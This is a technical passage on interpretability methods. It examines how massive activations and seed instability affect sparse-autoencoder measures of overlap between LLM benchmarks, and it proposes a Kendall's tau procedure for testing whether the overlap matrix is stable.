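Language models produce extremely large activations on a few tokens, often including the first. These massive activations are linked to how the model directs its attention, and some hardly depend on the text. Delisle and Tan found that they caused one direction to account for between 70 and 99.9 per cent of the variation in activation vectors in the middle layers of the models they studied.

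An SAE can represent this direction with one feature, or with several whose components in other directions cancel out. Both reconstruct it equally well, so SAEs with different seeds learn different sets of features. Each SAE had between 38 and 106 of these features, about 1 per cent of those in use, and at most 2.6 per cent of them recurred across seeds. On tokens with massive activations, features at least slightly aligned with the direction took about 63 of the 64 available places in three of the models.

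Dominant-direction features could inflate overlap, because any two benchmarks with tokens that activate them may share these features whatever the benchmarks test. The size of the effect depends on the method. Suppose two benchmarks each activate 1,000 other features and share 100 of them, a containment of 10 per cent. Adding the same 100 dominant-direction features to both footprints raises containment to 200/1,100, or 18 per cent. If each benchmark instead activates 5,000 other features and they share 500, containment rises only from 10 to 12 per cent. A method that reads every token will nearly always include dominant-direction features, but they have little effect on overlap when the footprint is large.

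Methods that weight features by strength could be more exposed, because features that reconstruct a very large vector probably have large scores. This may be partly why Bohacek and colleagues found that a feature for the start of a conversation was among the best covered in Llama. But Delisle and Tan didn't examine the SAE that produced that result.

The Qwen Team's benchmark comparison uses only the last token, so massive activations would affect it only if that token has one. If a prompt template ended with such a token, nearly all the active features could be the same for every question. This is unlikely in Llama 3.1 8B, because the dominance of massive activations almost disappears once the first token is excluded. It remains in Qwen2.5 7B, so other tokens must also have massive activations.

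The team removed extremely large activations when it trained its SAEs, but didn't state the cutoff. Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the typical size, and each removed about 0.8 per cent of activations at the layers they tested. Removing them almost eliminated the effect of the dominant direction on the measured quality of the SAEs. Someone comparing benchmarks should filter the activations from the questions in the same way. Otherwise the SAE has to encode vectors unlike any in its training data.

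Massive activations would also distort the experiment that removes the features two benchmarks share. In Delisle and Tan's tests, removing a dominant-direction feature did far more damage than removing a typical one, mostly by upsetting the cancellation between features. A few dominant-direction features in the shared set could therefore make the set look essential to mathematics, when removing it would damage almost any task. Delisle and Tan's simplest remedy is to exclude features even slightly aligned with the dominant direction, which removed no more than 4 per cent of the features in use.

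### Choosing an SAE by its quality scores

A researcher might hope to avoid these problems by choosing the SAE with the best published scores. The usual score is the share of variation in the activations that the SAE explains, and massive activations can make it almost meaningless. If $w_1$ is the dominant direction's share of the variation and the SAE rebuilds that direction almost exactly, then:

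$$\text{unexplained share outside the direction} \approx \frac{\text{unexplained share overall}}{1-w_1}$$

When $w_1$ is 0.999, an SAE that leaves 0.03 per cent of all the variation unexplained misses about 30 per cent of the variation outside the dominant direction. Delisle and Tan's own SAEs for Qwen2.5 7B explained 99.96 per cent of the variation overall, but missed 33 per cent of the variation outside that direction. Most of what distinguishes one question from another lies outside it, so an SAE with an excellent overall score could still miss much of the information needed to compare benchmarks.

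Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee stable features either. Delisle and Tan added a small penalty on the size of feature scores to their GPT-2 SAEs. Reconstruction and sparsity changed by less than 1 per cent, but the share of the 50 most important features that recurred across seeds rose from 6 to 95 per cent. The share across the whole dictionary rose from 46 to 57 per cent.

Delisle and Tan cite a May 2026 audit by David Chanin, *Are sparse autoencoder benchmarks reliable?*, which found that several SAE quality metrics are noisy or fail to track whether an SAE has recovered the true features. A small lead on such a metric is therefore a poor reason to choose one SAE over another for comparing benchmarks. Testing directly whether the overlap figures are stable would be better.

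### Why overlap may be more stable than features

Instability in individual features may matter less than it seems, because a researcher counts features on both benchmarks with the same SAE. The overlap matrix, the table of overlaps for every pair of benchmarks, has to be stable across SAEs, but a feature in one SAE doesn't need a counterpart in another. Two SAEs could have few features in common and still both give GSM8K a higher overlap with MATH than with a law exam.

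Some indirect evidence supports this. Li found that 71 per cent of the feature directions in one SAE could be closely approximated by combining directions from another, typically about five. So the second SAE often represents similar information but divides it differently. Delisle and Tan cite a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues that similarly concluded that individual features often fail to recur, but the spaces they span largely do recur.

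But overlap measures count features, not the information they carry, so a skill counts for more in an SAE that splits it into more features. The reply works only if these differences roughly cancel out across thousands of features, and whether they do needs to be measured.

The feature counts from Cao and colleagues give a little evidence of stability. Ranked by feature count, their six benchmarks come in the same order in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, although the models and SAEs are different. But these counts measure how many features each benchmark activates, not how many it shares with the others. Part of the agreement must also come from the number of questions in each benchmark, which is the same for both models.

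Competency Gaps includes two tests that are more relevant to stability. In one, Bohacek and colleagues reran the analysis 100 times, leaving out a fifth of the questions each time, and the scores hardly changed. Every rerun used the same SAE, so the test does not measure the effect of changing the seed or dictionary.

In the other, they replaced Llama's SAE with one for Gemma 2 2B. The distribution of coverage scores had a similar shape. Some themes also carried over, such as the start of a conversation or document, although the individual features belong to different dictionaries.

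Similarly shaped distributions of feature activation from two SAEs are weak evidence for a stable overlap matrix. Almost any set of benchmarks would probably activate a few features strongly and most weakly, so the distributions could have the same shape even if the two SAEs gave different results for which benchmarks are most alike.

### Testing the overlap matrix

The direct test is to compute the same matrix with many SAEs and see how much the ranking of benchmark pairs changes. The following example shows how this could work with the Qwen Team's eight benchmarks.

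1. Draw the same number of questions from each benchmark and put them all in the same prompt format.
2. Train at least five SAEs for one layer of one model, changing only the seed.
3. Calculate all 28 overlaps with each SAE, and rank the pairs from most to least alike.
4. Compare the rankings from every two SAEs using Kendall's τ.
5. Repeat the comparison with different dictionary sizes, then different layers, then different models, changing one thing at a time.
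6. Keep one SAE fixed and compare rankings from separate samples of questions. This shows how much the ranking changes when only the questions differ.

The last step provides the baseline. If two samples of questions give a τ of 0.85 with the same SAE, and two seeds give 0.84 with the same questions, the seed matters about as much as the choice of questions. If the two seeds instead give 0.5, the matrix depends heavily on the seed, which is arbitrary.

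As with the score correlations, a moderately high τ could come entirely from the division between code and other benchmarks. If the SAEs agreed only on that division, the expected τ would still be 0.52, because 195 of the 378 comparisons are between a same-group pair of benchmarks and a mixed pair. Researchers should therefore also report τ for the ten non-code pairs alone.

Studies should report the overlaps themselves as well as the rankings. A larger dictionary might lower every overlap by 20 percentage points without changing the order. The ranking would still be safe to use, but under a rule such as "drop any benchmark with more than 60 per cent overlap", the benchmarks dropped would depend on the SAE.

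Together, the Qwen Team's release and Gemma Scope already allow comparisons across layers, dictionary sizes and models. Comparing seeds requires training new SAEs. Li trained eight pairs of SAEs for Pythia-70M in about 21 hours on a single A100. Training SAEs for a model that can solve MATH problems would take much more computing, but it would only have to be done once.

If the seed affects the overlap matrix, a researcher can average the matrix over several SAEs trained with different seeds. Averaging over dictionary sizes makes less sense, because changing the size may change what counts as the same skill. It would be better to choose the size whose overlaps best predict score correlations on one set of benchmarks, then check that choice on held-out benchmarks.
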